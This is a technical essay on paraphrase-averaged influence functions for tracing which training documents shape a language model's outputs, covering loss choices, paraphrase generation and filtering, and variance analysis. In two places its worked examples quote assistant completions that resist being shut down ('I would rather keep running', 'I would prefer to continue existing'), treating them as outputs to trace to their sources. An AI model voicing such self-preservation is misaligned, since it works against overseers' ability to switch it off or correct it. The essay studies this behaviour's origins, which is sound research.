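Some weights could be negative. The correct-minus-incorrect score that Sindlinger and colleagues use would also work with two averages, one over rewordings of a true statement and one over rewordings of a false one. The benefit of subtracting would probably depend on the subject. Sindlinger and colleagues found the subtraction essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, but ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for facts and the other two constructions they studied.

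### Total or per-token log-probability

With a single completion, it makes no difference to the ranking whether f is the total log-probability or the mean per token, since the two gradients point in the same direction. With rewordings of different lengths, the choice affects the ranking, because dividing each text's log-probability by its own length Tₖ changes the weights within the average:

f_K(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/Tₖ) log p(yₖ | x; θ)

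When the average uses total log-probabilities, long rewordings tend to dominate, because the gradient of a text's log-probability is a sum of one term per token. The magnitude of that sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens if the terms all point the same way, and with its square root if they point in unrelated directions. A 50-token rewording would therefore contribute a gradient between 2.2 and 5 times as large as a 10-token one. Grosse and colleagues consider the same two extremes when they approximate the curvature.

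Per-token means avoid that imbalance but give less weight to the words that carry the content. Suppose each word is a token, and the paraphrase set contains "Paris" and "The capital of France is the city of Paris". With totals, "Paris" counts fully in both texts, and the sentence's other eight words add their own influence. With per-token means, "Paris" counts fully in the short answer but only one ninth as much in the sentence. The result also depends on how the tokeniser splits text. A translation into a language that it splits into small fragments has more tokens without having more content.

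Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, also discuss length normalisation, but for measuring how uncertain a model is of its answers. A text's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so long answers contribute more to the total uncertainty. They interpret length normalisation as assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true. They note that it has little theoretical justification despite its empirical success.

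Attribution researchers differ on whether to sum or average the loss over tokens. Grosse and colleagues sum it for both training documents and completions, because their curvature formula requires a summed loss. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a per-token mean. Kim and colleagues also use a mean, and they compare gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. An investigator could similarly scale the gradient of each rewording in a paraphrase set to length one before averaging, which is equivalent to weighting each rewording by the inverse of its gradient's length.

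No study compares these options on paraphrase sets. Totals have the clearest meaning because only they measure the probability of generating the whole text. The simplest way to limit the dominance of long texts is to use totals with paraphrases of similar length.

### Surprising tokens and awkward rewordings

Rewordings of equal length can still contribute unequally to the average gradient, because each token's gradient has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor comes from the model's last step, which converts each possible token's score (its logit) into a probability. Raising the correct token's logit raises log p at a rate of 1 − p, while raising any other token's logit lowers log p at a rate equal to that other token's probability. All these rates approach zero as p approaches 1. Yu and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to the logits has a length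 between roughly 1 − p and 1.41 × (1 − p).

Suppose a fluent and an awkward rewording each have ten tokens, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.9 in the fluent one and 0.2 in the awkward one. The factors 1 − p then sum to 1 for the fluent rewording and 8 for the awkward one, so the awkward one could contribute about eight times as much to the average gradient, although both have the same nominal weight. This comparison covers only gradients with respect to the logits. Gradients with respect to the model's weights also depend on the rest of the network and on how closely the tokens' gradients align.

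A stilted translation or an odd synonym can thus affect the ranking more than a natural sentence does. If the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that express it have probabilities near 1 and contribute little. This is not an error in the score, since the log-probabilities of those tokens can hardly increase. But much of the gradient may then come from choices of phrasing, and the averaging has to cancel that part.

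Yu and colleagues' alternative is to replace each token's log-probability with its log-odds, whose gradient lacks the factor. With respect to the logits, that gradient always has a length between about 1 and 1.41. Applied to a paraphrase set, the target would become:

f(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ log[pₖₜ / (1 − pₖₜ)]

Here pₖₜ is the probability of token t in rewording k, given the prompt and the rewording's earlier tokens. The replacement has to happen token by token because the probability of a whole 50-token text is so close to zero that its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal.

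In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient dot product with the standard loss found 1 per cent of the source documents on the function task with decoys and 50 documents per fact. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35 per cent, keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised it to 30 per cent, and doing both raised it to 100 per cent. Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

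Retraining also supported the change of loss. In the FTRACE-TREX removal test, log-odds increased the accuracy drop for TRAK from 8 to 40 per cent, and log-odds with token selection increased the drop for EK-FAC from 30 to 46 per cent. Token selection mattered much less on this benchmark, where it changed the drop by at most six points after the switch to log-odds.

These gains may not carry over to a paraphrase average, because they came from changing the loss for the training documents and every test answer was a single token, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation. In a paraphrase set, log-odds would stop awkward tokens from dominating, but predictable ones such as the "of" in "capital of" would count about as much as the name of the capital. Long rewordings would keep their advantage. The target would also no longer be a log-probability, so a score could not be read as a change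 in how likely the model is to produce a text.

### The log of the summed probability

Another way to combine wordings is to add up their probabilities and then take the logarithm:

g(θ) = log Σ_y p(y | x; θ), where y runs over all texts that mean the same as c

Kuhn and colleagues call this sum the probability of a meaning. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, the probability of that meaning is 0.9. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) likewise groups continuations with the same meaning, and separately records the probability that falls outside its groups.

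An example with two wordings shows the difference from a mean of logarithms. Suppose the wordings have probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001, and a training document doubles one probability and leaves the other unchanged.

| Change | Rise in the mean log-probability | Rise in the log of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 becomes 0.02 | 0.347 | 0.688 |
| 0.0001 becomes 0.0002 | 0.347 | 0.010 |

The mean rises by the same amount in both cases, even though the model would hardly ever use the second wording. The log of the sum rises almost 70 times as much when the probability of the common wording doubles as when that of the rare one does. Kuhn and colleagues point to a related difficulty in estimating entropy, which is also an average of logarithms. They note that improbable sentences dominate the average because their logarithms are large and negative.

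For influence scores, the two targets differ only in how they weight the wordings. The gradient of g is an average of the gradients of the individual log-probabilities, weighted by each wording's share of the total probability. In the example, these weights are 99 per cent and 1 per cent, whereas the mean gives each wording 50 per cent.

The log of the sum fits the natural question of whether removing this document would make the model less likely to say this at all. For a long completion, however, it may do little to reduce the influence of wording. Suppose the original and a rewording each have 50 tokens, and the rewording's log-probability is lower by 0.2 per token on average. Its total is then lower by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less probable than the original. In a short list that includes the original, the original would have nearly all the weight, and the scores would be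 almost the same as for the exact string. The mean prevents this by weighting all wordings equally, including those the model rarely uses.

A short list also leaves out most of the ways to say something. For the log of the sum, this matters more if the model often uses the missing wordings. The investigator can avoid this problem by sampling completions from the model, keeping every one that means the same as c, and averaging their gradients. This average estimates the gradient of g, and common wordings have more weight in it because they appear more often in the sample. The two targets therefore give the same scores in the limit if the paraphraser is the model's own distribution over texts with that meaning, held fixed at the final weights.

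A third possibility is to use only the most probable wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option in a multiple-choice test by the log-likelihood of its best paraphrase. This maximum is close to the log of the summed likelihoods, which can exceed it by at most log K for K wordings. Taking the maximum usually raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts, but small differences affected accuracy. On an English science test, wrong options gained 1.79 and right ones 1.50, and a small model's accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On a harder test in Spanish, wrong options gained 1.71 and right ones 1.83, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. As a target for attribution, the maximum would again tie the score to a single string, though perhaps not the one the model produced.

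### Concept Influence

The Concept Influence method of Kowal and colleagues avoids rewordings by replacing the log-probability of the output with the strength of the model's internal activity along a chosen direction at one layer. The rest of the formula stays the same. Scoring 1,000 training examples took them 1,170 seconds, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. The investigator needs a layer, a test input and a direction, which can come from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks the activity down into separate features). The test input still affects the scores, so its wording may too. The method suits a broad trait for which someone can find a reliable direction. A paraphrase average can target a specific statement without such a direction, but it requires rewordings that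 preserve the statement's meaning.

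## Making the set of rewordings

To build a paraphrase set, an investigator decides what content to hold fixed, generates candidate texts, rejects those that change the content, removes near-duplicates, and checks that the remaining texts are plausible under the model. The closest published procedure is in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether a model's confidence in a fact depends on its phrasing. For each statement or question, the researchers generated ten paraphrases with the language model Mixtral, deleted repeats, and kept those that an automatic test judged equivalent to the original, about eight on average. They did not compute influence, but most of their steps carry over. They did not need to decide what content to hold fixed because each input concerned a single fact, such as a person's profession.

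### Deciding what to hold fixed

A free-form completion usually contains several claims, along with a tone and a style. Suppose an assistant that expects to be switched off replies, "I'm sorry, but I would rather keep running, because I enjoy helping people." An investigator could require every rewording to keep only the preference, the preference and its reason, or the preference, the reason and the apology.

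The choice affects which documents score highly, because averaging treats what every rewording shares as content and the rest as wording. If every rewording apologises, customer-service dialogues that taught the model to apologise can rank near the top. If most rewordings leave the apology out, those dialogues lose most of that score, and stories about machines that want to keep existing should rise relative to them. The two rankings are answers to different questions, and writing down the content before computing any scores keeps the investigator from choosing the question with the more appealing answer.

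Deciding what counts as a rewording can also require judgments about single words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sorts hedges with written rules that merge "most possibly" with "most likely" but keep "not certain" apart from "uncertain", though the reverse would also be reasonable. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning. That makes sense for marking answers, but in a paraphrase set it would shift credit from documents about medieval history to documents about the modern country.

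### Sources of candidates

The simplest way to make rewordings is to prompt a language model. Mahaut and colleagues instructed the model not to "add additional details" or "omit any details", and to keep each sentence natural. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, required the paraphraser to keep numbers, units and names unchanged.

Such rules do not always work. *Select or Project?* instructed GPT-4o-mini to rewrite text without changing its meaning, but for fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts, the model carried out the request in the text instead. One prompt was "translate into English" followed by a German sentence about a train, and the "paraphrase" was an English sentence about a train arriving in Frankfurt. Influence scores for that text would point toward documents about trains rather than requests for translation. Completions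 that contain instructions, such as recipes or exam questions, carry the same risk.

Navarro Carranza automatically checked that each rewording was not empty, differed from the original and was at least 60 per cent as long. If a rewording failed, the paraphraser tried again up to three times, and if those attempts failed too, the original was used instead. None of the checks compared meanings, and a manual review still found added and missing information. In a paraphrase set, this fallback would also silently give the original wording extra weight.

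Dedicated paraphrase models offer finer control. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model, on novels that had more than one English translation. They aligned the translations sentence by sentence, shuffled the sentences of one, and trained the model to turn it into the other. They labelled each of the 6.3 million training pairs with two numbers, one for how much the words differed and one for how much their order differed. A user can set these numbers to request, for example, roughly 40 per cent new words and no reordering. DIPPER also takes the surrounding text, including the prompt, as input.

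*TATA* (2023) sets DIPPER's level of word change to 20 out of 100, noting that DIPPER tends to change proper nouns when asked for many new words. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) also uses 20, with no reordering. A setting this low protects names but keeps most of the original wording, so it may do little for attribution.

Krishna and colleagues had three English teachers and editors rate 60 of DIPPER's rewrites for fidelity on a five-point scale. More than 80 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5, but all three raters agreed on only 28 per cent of the pairs. Changes in meaning can be small. In the source text of one pair from the rating interface, shrapnel caused most of the *other* damage to a warship, beyond what the preceding sentences described, but in the rewrite it caused most of the total damage.

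Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. It uses no instruction that a model could mistake for a request, but it gives little control over what changes, and either step can introduce errors. Direct translation skips the return step and changes nearly every word, but it has other problems, discussed below.

Human writers can preserve a joke or a tone that software would miss, but they cost much more per text. They also depart further from the original than software does. On the similarity measure that Krishna and colleagues used, different human translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76, while most of DIPPER's rewrites scored higher. Unrelated paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09.

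Mixing sources of rewordings is sensible because each source has its own habits of phrasing. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could distinguish the model's one- or two-sentence summaries from human ones almost perfectly.

### Testing for the same meaning

The usual test for accepting a rewording comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who treat two texts as equivalent if each entails the other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "George Washington, a Virginian, was the first President" entails "George Washington was the first President", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't say he was a Virginian. Testing both directions catches added and missing details.

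Kuhn and colleagues automated the test with a natural-language inference model, a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The results matched their hand labels 92.7 per cent of the time on trivia answers and 95.5 per cent on answers about a passage. These answers were short, and the classifier has more chances to make mistakes on longer completions.

A judge can err by rejecting good rewordings. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an entailment model that treated paraphrased claims as unsupported by their source. A judge built on that model scored 0.621 on a fact-checking benchmark where a specialised model had scored 0.750. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), the two-way test rejected a pair of correct descriptions of heating ice because they gave the information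 in different orders. Besides wasting candidates, these errors hurt attribution by removing the rewordings that differ most from the original, so the remaining set still shares much of the original's wording.

Filtering by embedding similarity instead would create the opposite problem, because the filter would accept almost anything on the right topic. Embedding models turn texts into vectors, and texts on the same subject tend to get similar vectors. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), models' answers had a similarity above 99 per cent to reference summaries, but an entailment model labelled only 3.4 to 9.0 per cent of the answers as entailment and nearly all the rest as neutral.

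A language model can also serve as the judge. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a language model, an entailment classifier and an embedding method with a person's grouping of equivalent answers, and none was best on every measure. The judge's size mattered little in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, where judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters differed in accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. When they disagreed, the smaller judge was usually stricter, especially with less obvious rewordings.

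*BALAR* (2026) loosens the rule by accepting a pair if one text entails the other, even if the reverse is neutral, so that an answer can leave out minor details. Using this looser rule to build a paraphrase set would reduce the credit of documents that taught those details. If half the rewordings of a sentence about Washington omit the year he took office, a document that taught the model only the year would lose about half its score.

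The investigator needs to check whichever test they choose on texts it should reject. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote suitable examples in *DataDignity*, for a benchmark of invented encyclopedia articles. Each "anti-document" keeps an article's topic and as much of its wording as possible, but leaves out the facts needed to answer five questions about the article. If a test accepts a completion edited in a similar way, it is responding to topic rather than content.

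It is also safer to generate every candidate from the original and test it against the original. A paraphrase of a paraphrase can drift in meaning, and comparing each text only with its nearest neighbour can miss the drift. The grouping method in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) allows such drift because it joins texts through chains of equivalent pairs and may never compare the two ends of a chain directly.

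### Hard cases

A rewording that drops a hedge should fail the test, because "The drug works" entails "The drug may work", but not the reverse. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes how expressions of uncertainty in radiology reports weaken as language models repeatedly paraphrase them, while similarity scores stay high. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found a related mistake in entailment models, which may treat an event that someone only anticipated, such as cold weather on a trip, as having happened.

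The same study found that entailment models often treat reported speech as fact. "Roosevelt said that the only thing we have to fear is fear itself" does not entail that he was right, but a filter might accept a rewording that leaves Roosevelt out. Rewording the quotation is also a problem, because the sentence then no longer reports what Roosevelt said. An investigator who wants to know where the model learned the quotation has to keep it verbatim and vary only the words around it. Averaging will then change little, and near-identical copies of the quotation will rank highly, as they should. An investigator interested in the idea can drop the name and reword everything.

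The entailment test doesn't detect differences in tone. "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "Museum's shut Mondays, mate" entail each other, but a document that taught the model to write formally would support only the first. The test also gives the wrong result for irony when it takes the sentence literally. If someone says "Lovely weather" during a storm, the test would accept "The weather is pleasant", which reverses the meaning, and reject "The weather is awful", which preserves it. The judge's input has to mention the storm, or the investigator has to write out the intended meaning first and test candidates against that.

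A pun may have no rewordings. Changing "The banker quit because she had lost interest" to "The banker quit because she was bored" keeps one of the two meanings but loses the joke. If the goal is to explain the joke, the exact-string target is the better choice, because averaging over other puns would trace the model's tendency to make puns rather than the source of this one.

Code needs a different test because a command does not entail anything. The natural substitute is to check whether two pieces of code behave the same way. In Python, `x = x + y` and `x += y` give the same result when x and y are numbers. When they are lists, the second version modifies the existing list, which also affects any other variable that refers to it. The investigator therefore has to decide which inputs to consider when judging whether two pieces of code are equivalent.

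Mutual entailment is too weak a test for proofs. All theorems follow from the axioms, so in strict logic each entails every other, and a proof that 7 is prime would pass as a rewording of a proof that √2 is irrational. The investigator has to compare the steps as well as the conclusions, and decide whether two different proofs of one theorem have the same content, because a document that taught the model one method may not help it produce the other. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models labelled pairs of statements from category theory with 71 to 91 per cent accuracy. Most had trouble with neutral pairs, which a filter must reject. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, so newer ones probably do better.

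### Near-duplicates and implausible texts

Candidates that pass the filter may still be almost identical to one another. Mahaut and colleagues give several paraphrases of a statement about the television series *The Munsters*. Three differ only in whether the series was first "shown", "transmitted" or "broadcasted" on the Bravo network. Keeping all three would give one sentence pattern three times the weight of any other.

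The threshold for removing near-duplicates must suit the length of the text. For their encyclopedia articles, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier used a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items in either text) of 0.85. If the items are single words, replacing one word in a sentence with n different words gives a similarity of (n − 1)/(n + 1). For nine words, that is 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 would keep both versions. One-word substitutions reach 0.85 only in sentences with 13 or more different words. Short completions therefore need a lower threshold or a manual check.

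The last check is whether the texts are plausible under the model being studied. Some of the rewordings that Mahaut and colleagues obtained are stilted. For example, a question about the city where Louis Renault was born became "In what metropolis did Louis Renault make his appearance?" An unexpected word such as "metropolis" could affect the ranking more than the rest of the sentence does. The investigator can compute each candidate's average log-probability per token and inspect any text that scores far below the others.

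It is best to remove only clear outliers, because a strict cut-off would keep the wordings to which the model already assigns high probability, and these are likely to resemble the original. When the completion has several sentences, rewording them together also helps. In 71 to 83 per cent of comparisons, depending on the settings, GPT-3.5 assigned higher probability to DIPPER's rewrites when DIPPER rewrote three sentences at a time rather than one.

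### Short answers and word order

A completion such as "George Washington" has almost nothing to reword. "Washington" alone is ambiguous, and "President Washington" still contains the name. Short answers are common in attribution benchmarks. In *DataDignity*, for example, the reference answers have at most five words.

One solution is to expand the answer into a statement. A full sentence would be ungrammatical after the prompt "The first President of the United States was", so the investigator must change the prompt to a question, such as "Who was the first President of the United States?" The set can then include "It was George Washington" and "George Washington held the office first". The entailment test also needs the question as input. Kuhn and colleagues point out that "Paris." entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to a question about France's capital it entails "The capital of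 France is Paris". Expansion adds words that the investigator may not care about, but those repeated from the question should have little effect because the model can easily predict them.

The other solution is to keep the answer and reword the prompt:

f(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(c | xₖ; θ)

Here x₁ to x_K are different ways of asking the same question. This target measures how strongly the model gives the answer regardless of how the question is worded, which differs from the original definition but suits facts well. Prompts are easy to vary. Mahaut and colleagues list seven alternatives to "What is George Rankin's occupation?", including "What line of work is George Rankin in?"

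The answer must stay fixed when the prompt changes, because a fresh answer to the same question can have different content. In *Select or Project?*, GPT-4o-mini reworded both the prompt and the answer of a training example, and the gradient of the new pair identified the original among five similar candidates 99.3 per cent of the time. When the model under study wrote a fresh answer to the reworded prompt, the figure fell to 21.8 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

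A statement should also appear in both orders, since Grosse and colleagues found that a document loses most of its influence when it states a fact in the opposite order from the query. Half of the set could put Washington's name before the presidency, and half after it. DIPPER learned to reorder text by shuffling whole sentences, so it may be poorly suited to reordering the parts within a sentence. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, built a model that does this by proposing new arrangements of a sentence and then writing a paraphrase to fit each one. Prompted models can also reorder a sentence. Mixtral, for example, produced "Acting is the profession of Michie Mee".

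A prompt that already mentions the presidency undoes this balance. A prompt such as "State a fact about American history" allows either order, but the target then also measures how likely the model is to mention Washington at all, so documents that make him a prominent topic gain influence. It may be impossible to balance the order without changing what the target measures.

### Translations

Translations are attractive as rewordings because they share very few words with the original. However, a sentence of 12 tokens in English might have 25 in a language that the tokeniser handles badly, so the investigator should count tokens before computing scores and adjust the weights if necessary.

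A correct translation can still be a poor test of a model's knowledge. Mahaut and colleagues machine-translated their statements into French and Polish, then checked a sample of 100 by hand and found almost no errors. They used a classifier trained on each model's internal activity to estimate the model's confidence that each statement was true. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates for the English statements and those for their translations.

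| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, 40 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Falcon's developers describe its ability in Polish as limited. With the smaller Falcon model, much of the influence on a Polish sentence could come from documents that taught the model Polish. But the classifier was trained only on English, so part of the drop may be due to the classifier rather than the model.

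If the completion is translated into French but the prompt stays in English, the first French word may have a probability of 0.001 or less, because a model will rarely answer an English question in French. That word's gradient will favour documents that switch between languages. Translating the prompt too, or asking in it for an answer in French, avoids this.

### A worked set

Suppose the prompt is "Give one finding from health research" and the completion is "Drinking coffee may lower the risk of liver disease." The investigator decides to keep the cause, the effect and the uncertainty fixed, and to treat "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity to the original, computed on single words.

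| | Candidate | Verdict | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee consumption might reduce the likelihood of liver disease. | Keep | 0.38 |
| 2 | The risk of liver disease may fall if a person drinks coffee. | Keep | 0.50 |
| 3 | Having coffee could make liver disease less likely. | Keep | 0.21 |
| 4 | Liver disease may become less likely as a result of drinking coffee. | Keep | 0.40 |
| 5 | Drinking coffee lowers the risk of liver disease. | Reject | 0.70 |
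| 6 | Boire du café pourrait réduire le risque de maladie du foie. | Keep | 0 |

Candidate 5 fails because it drops the hedge, so it entails the original but is not entailed by it. Its wording is the closest to the original, so a filter based on shared words would have ranked it first. Including it would give some credit to documents that present the effect as certain.

Three of the five remaining texts mention coffee first, and two mention liver disease first. The investigator can give the two orders equal weight by assigning 1/6 to each of candidates 1, 3 and 6, and 1/4 to each of candidates 2 and 4. For candidate 6, the prompt should be in French.

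## How averaging reduces influence tied to phrasing

A document's score for the paraphrase-averaged target is the mean of its scores for the separate rewordings, because the influence formula is linear in the gradient of f. Write v(z) = H⁻¹ ∇ log p(z; θ) for the direction in which document z moves the weights. The rewording does not appear in v(z), so v(z) comes out of the sum:

I_K(z) = [(1/K) Σₖ ∇ log p(yₖ | x; θ)]ᵀ v(z) = (1/K) Σₖ Iₖ(z)

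Here Iₖ(z) is the document's score for rewording k alone. The equation also lets the investigator average the gradients first and score each document once.

Averaging over paraphrases changes only the completion's side of the formula. Errors in the curvature approximation and peculiarities of the document's own gradient enter every Iₖ(z) through v(z), so averaging does not remove them. For example, the short decoys in Yu and colleagues' benchmark gained an advantage from the way methods averaged over a document's tokens, and they would keep it however many paraphrases the investigator used.

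Other attribution methods share this property. Kowal and colleagues give the sum of losses over a whole test set as one example of a behaviour to attribute. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Linearity is one of the rule's axioms, so a document's score for a set of texts is the sum of its scores for each text. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples many sets of weights close to the final ones and measures how the loss on a document varies together with f. The score is a covariance, so when f is the mean of several functions, the document's score is the mean of its scores for each function.

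Ranks do not average this way. A document that ranks first on one wording and 1,000th on nine others has an average rank of about 900, yet it can have the highest mean score. Cosines and correlations do not average this way either, because they rescale each rewording's score by a different amount.

### A ranking example

Suppose document A shares only a phrase with the original completion. It scores 0.10 on the original and 0 on every rewording. Document B states the same idea as the completion in different words and scores 0.02 on every wording, including the original.

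| Wordings in the set | Mean score of A | Mean score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | A |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | B |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.02 | B |

The numbers are invented, but documents like A exist. When Grosse and colleagues traced the assistant's refusal to be shut down, the completion included the words "I would prefer to continue existing". For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings with the dialogue. One was a news report about an Israeli coalition government that, without a majority, had "no right to continue existing". Another described Anglican churches in the American colonies that were used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, wants its crew to stay. With a rewording such as "I'd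 rather you left me switched on", the first two passages should lose most of their score and the third much less.

The example depends on the other wordings dropping the shared phrase. If three of the ten wordings repeat it and A scores 0.10 on each of them, A's mean is 0.03 and it ranks above B again. The example also depends on the size of the first score. For a school arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips, one of the small model's top passages came from a lawsuit over an elevator accident. It scored 0.411, and its visible link to the problem was the word "clips". If the original wording were the only one to use that word, at least 21 wordings would be needed to bring the passage's mean below 0.02.

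Each rewording also matches some documents only because of its particular phrasing. For example, a text that says "left me switched on" will match some passage about household appliances. Averaging keeps these matches but gives each a small share of the total, while a document like B scores on every wording.

### The variance formula

The two documents are extreme cases. More generally, each score is the sum of a part common to all wordings and a part peculiar to one:

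Iₖ(z) = C(z) + Wₖ(z)

C(z) stands for the content influence and Wₖ(z) for the wording influence. Averaging leaves C(z) alone and replaces the separate Wₖ(z) with their mean. Suppose that, across training documents, every Wₖ has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of K such parts consists of K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of their mean:

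Var[(1/K) Σₖ Wₖ] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

The correlation is usually positive because rewordings from the same paraphraser tend to be phrased in similar ways. The table gives the remaining variance when σ² = 1.

| Wordings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.505 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

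When the correlation between wordings is ρ = 0.2, averaging over ten wordings removes 72 per cent of the variance, and adding ninety more raises that to only 79 per cent. The variance never falls below 20 per cent of its single-wording value, the level five uncorrelated wordings would reach. No number of correlated wordings does better than 1/ρ uncorrelated ones. Once the set has about ten wordings, lowering ρ therefore reduces the variance more than raising their number, K.

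How much averaging improves the ranking also depends on how much the content influence varies across documents. Suppose C(z) has a variance of 0.25 and is uncorrelated with the wording parts, with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2. The exact-string score then has a correlation of 0.45 with C(z). Averaging over ten wordings raises the correlation to 0.69, and the limit for very large K is 0.75. Even in that limit, the wording parts account for almost half of the variance in the scores.

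Variance describes typical documents, but an investigator reads only the highest-scoring ones. Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores have a heavy tail that roughly follows a power law, so extreme scores are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose phrase matches follow such a law, with the number scoring above s proportional to s^−α, and each document matches only one wording. Averaging over K wordings then produces K times as many matches, each with 1/K of its original score, so the number above any fixed threshold is multiplied by K^(1−α). Ten wordings cut that number by 90 per cent if α = 2 but leave it unchanged if α = 1. Nobody has measured α for phrase matches alone.

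### Names and numbers that survive rewording

Averaging does not separate meaning from other things the rewordings share. A completion's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a document's score is also a sum, with one term per token. If every rewording contains "Warsaw", that token adds to the score of a document that only mentions Warsaw each time. C(z) therefore includes this contribution, along with the influence of documents that say Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

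In the Astrobia test, the sentences that began with "Zorald Pfaff" kept a little influence because of the name alone, and averaging would preserve that influence. The same would happen with the passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination, which scored 2.57 on the small model, because any faithful rewording of a joke about Nickelback has to name the band. This could affect much of a ranking, since two thirds of the top-ranked sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found for Wikipedia facts named only one of the fact's two entities.

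These mentions may help cause the answer, so they are not necessarily errors. Sindlinger and colleagues found a hint of this when they removed sentences about some facts and retrained the model, which then got right some other facts that the full model had got wrong. They suggest, for example, that removing "Warsaw" as a competing answer lets the model correctly name "Prague" as the Czech capital. If so, mentions of Warsaw had affected an answer about another country. An investigator should keep such documents when tracing the causes of the answer but disregard them when looking for the source of the fact.

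Numbers and dates are a little easier to vary, since "3" can become "three" and a distance in miles can become one in kilometres. Translation into another script also changes the spelling of names. For example, "Warsaw" becomes "Варшава" in Russian. How much this helps depends on how closely related the two spellings are in the model, because more influence passes between spellings that are more closely related.

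One could also subtract a second average, taken over rewordings of a false statement. If the false statement is "The capital of Poland is not Warsaw", the sentences in both averages contain the same names in the same order, so the scores of documents that merely mention those names should largely cancel. Sindlinger and colleagues used a wrong sentence that named a different answer, such as "Paris is in Germany", so a bare mention of France still counted in favour of the right one. The drawback of the negated version is that a document stating the fact probably also makes parts of the negated sentence more likely, and so loses some of its score. Nobody has tried the negated version with averages.

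### Format as a common part

The format of an answer can survive in the same way. Kim and colleagues use a decomposition much like the one above to correct their similarity measure. They write each example's gradient, scaled to length one, as a direction shared by the whole dataset plus independent noise:

gᵢ = √c · μ + √(1 − c) · ηᵢ

Here μ is the shared direction, ηᵢ is the noise, and c is the average cosine between two examples from the dataset. The mean of K such gradients has an expected squared length of c + (1 − c)/K, which is the variance formula with c in place of ρ. If c is 0.1, the shared direction accounts for 10 per cent of the squared length of a single gradient and 53 per cent for the mean of ten. Averaging thus increases the relative contribution of whatever the texts share.

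The texts in these datasets shared mostly their answer format. Each dataset contained 64 different questions, so the content of any one question averaged out as noise. In a paraphrase set, the statement stays the same, so its content is part of the shared direction. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a common format would also be part of that direction, perhaps the larger part. Sets that mix full sentences, fragments and list items would dilute the format's contribution, provided that the format is not part of the behaviour under study.

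### Documents that matter only through their phrasing

Averaging over paraphrases lowers the score of a document that influences the output only through its wording. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user wants to trace. Grosse and colleagues gave a 52-billion-parameter model the prompt "Happy families are all alike;" and the completion "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." The top passage, with a score of only 0.009, was a review of the novel *The Dinner* that quotes Tolstoy's sentence. If all of that score came from the wording, averaging over ten phrasings would reduce it to 0.0009. Documents about the many ways families can be unhappy could then rank above the review.

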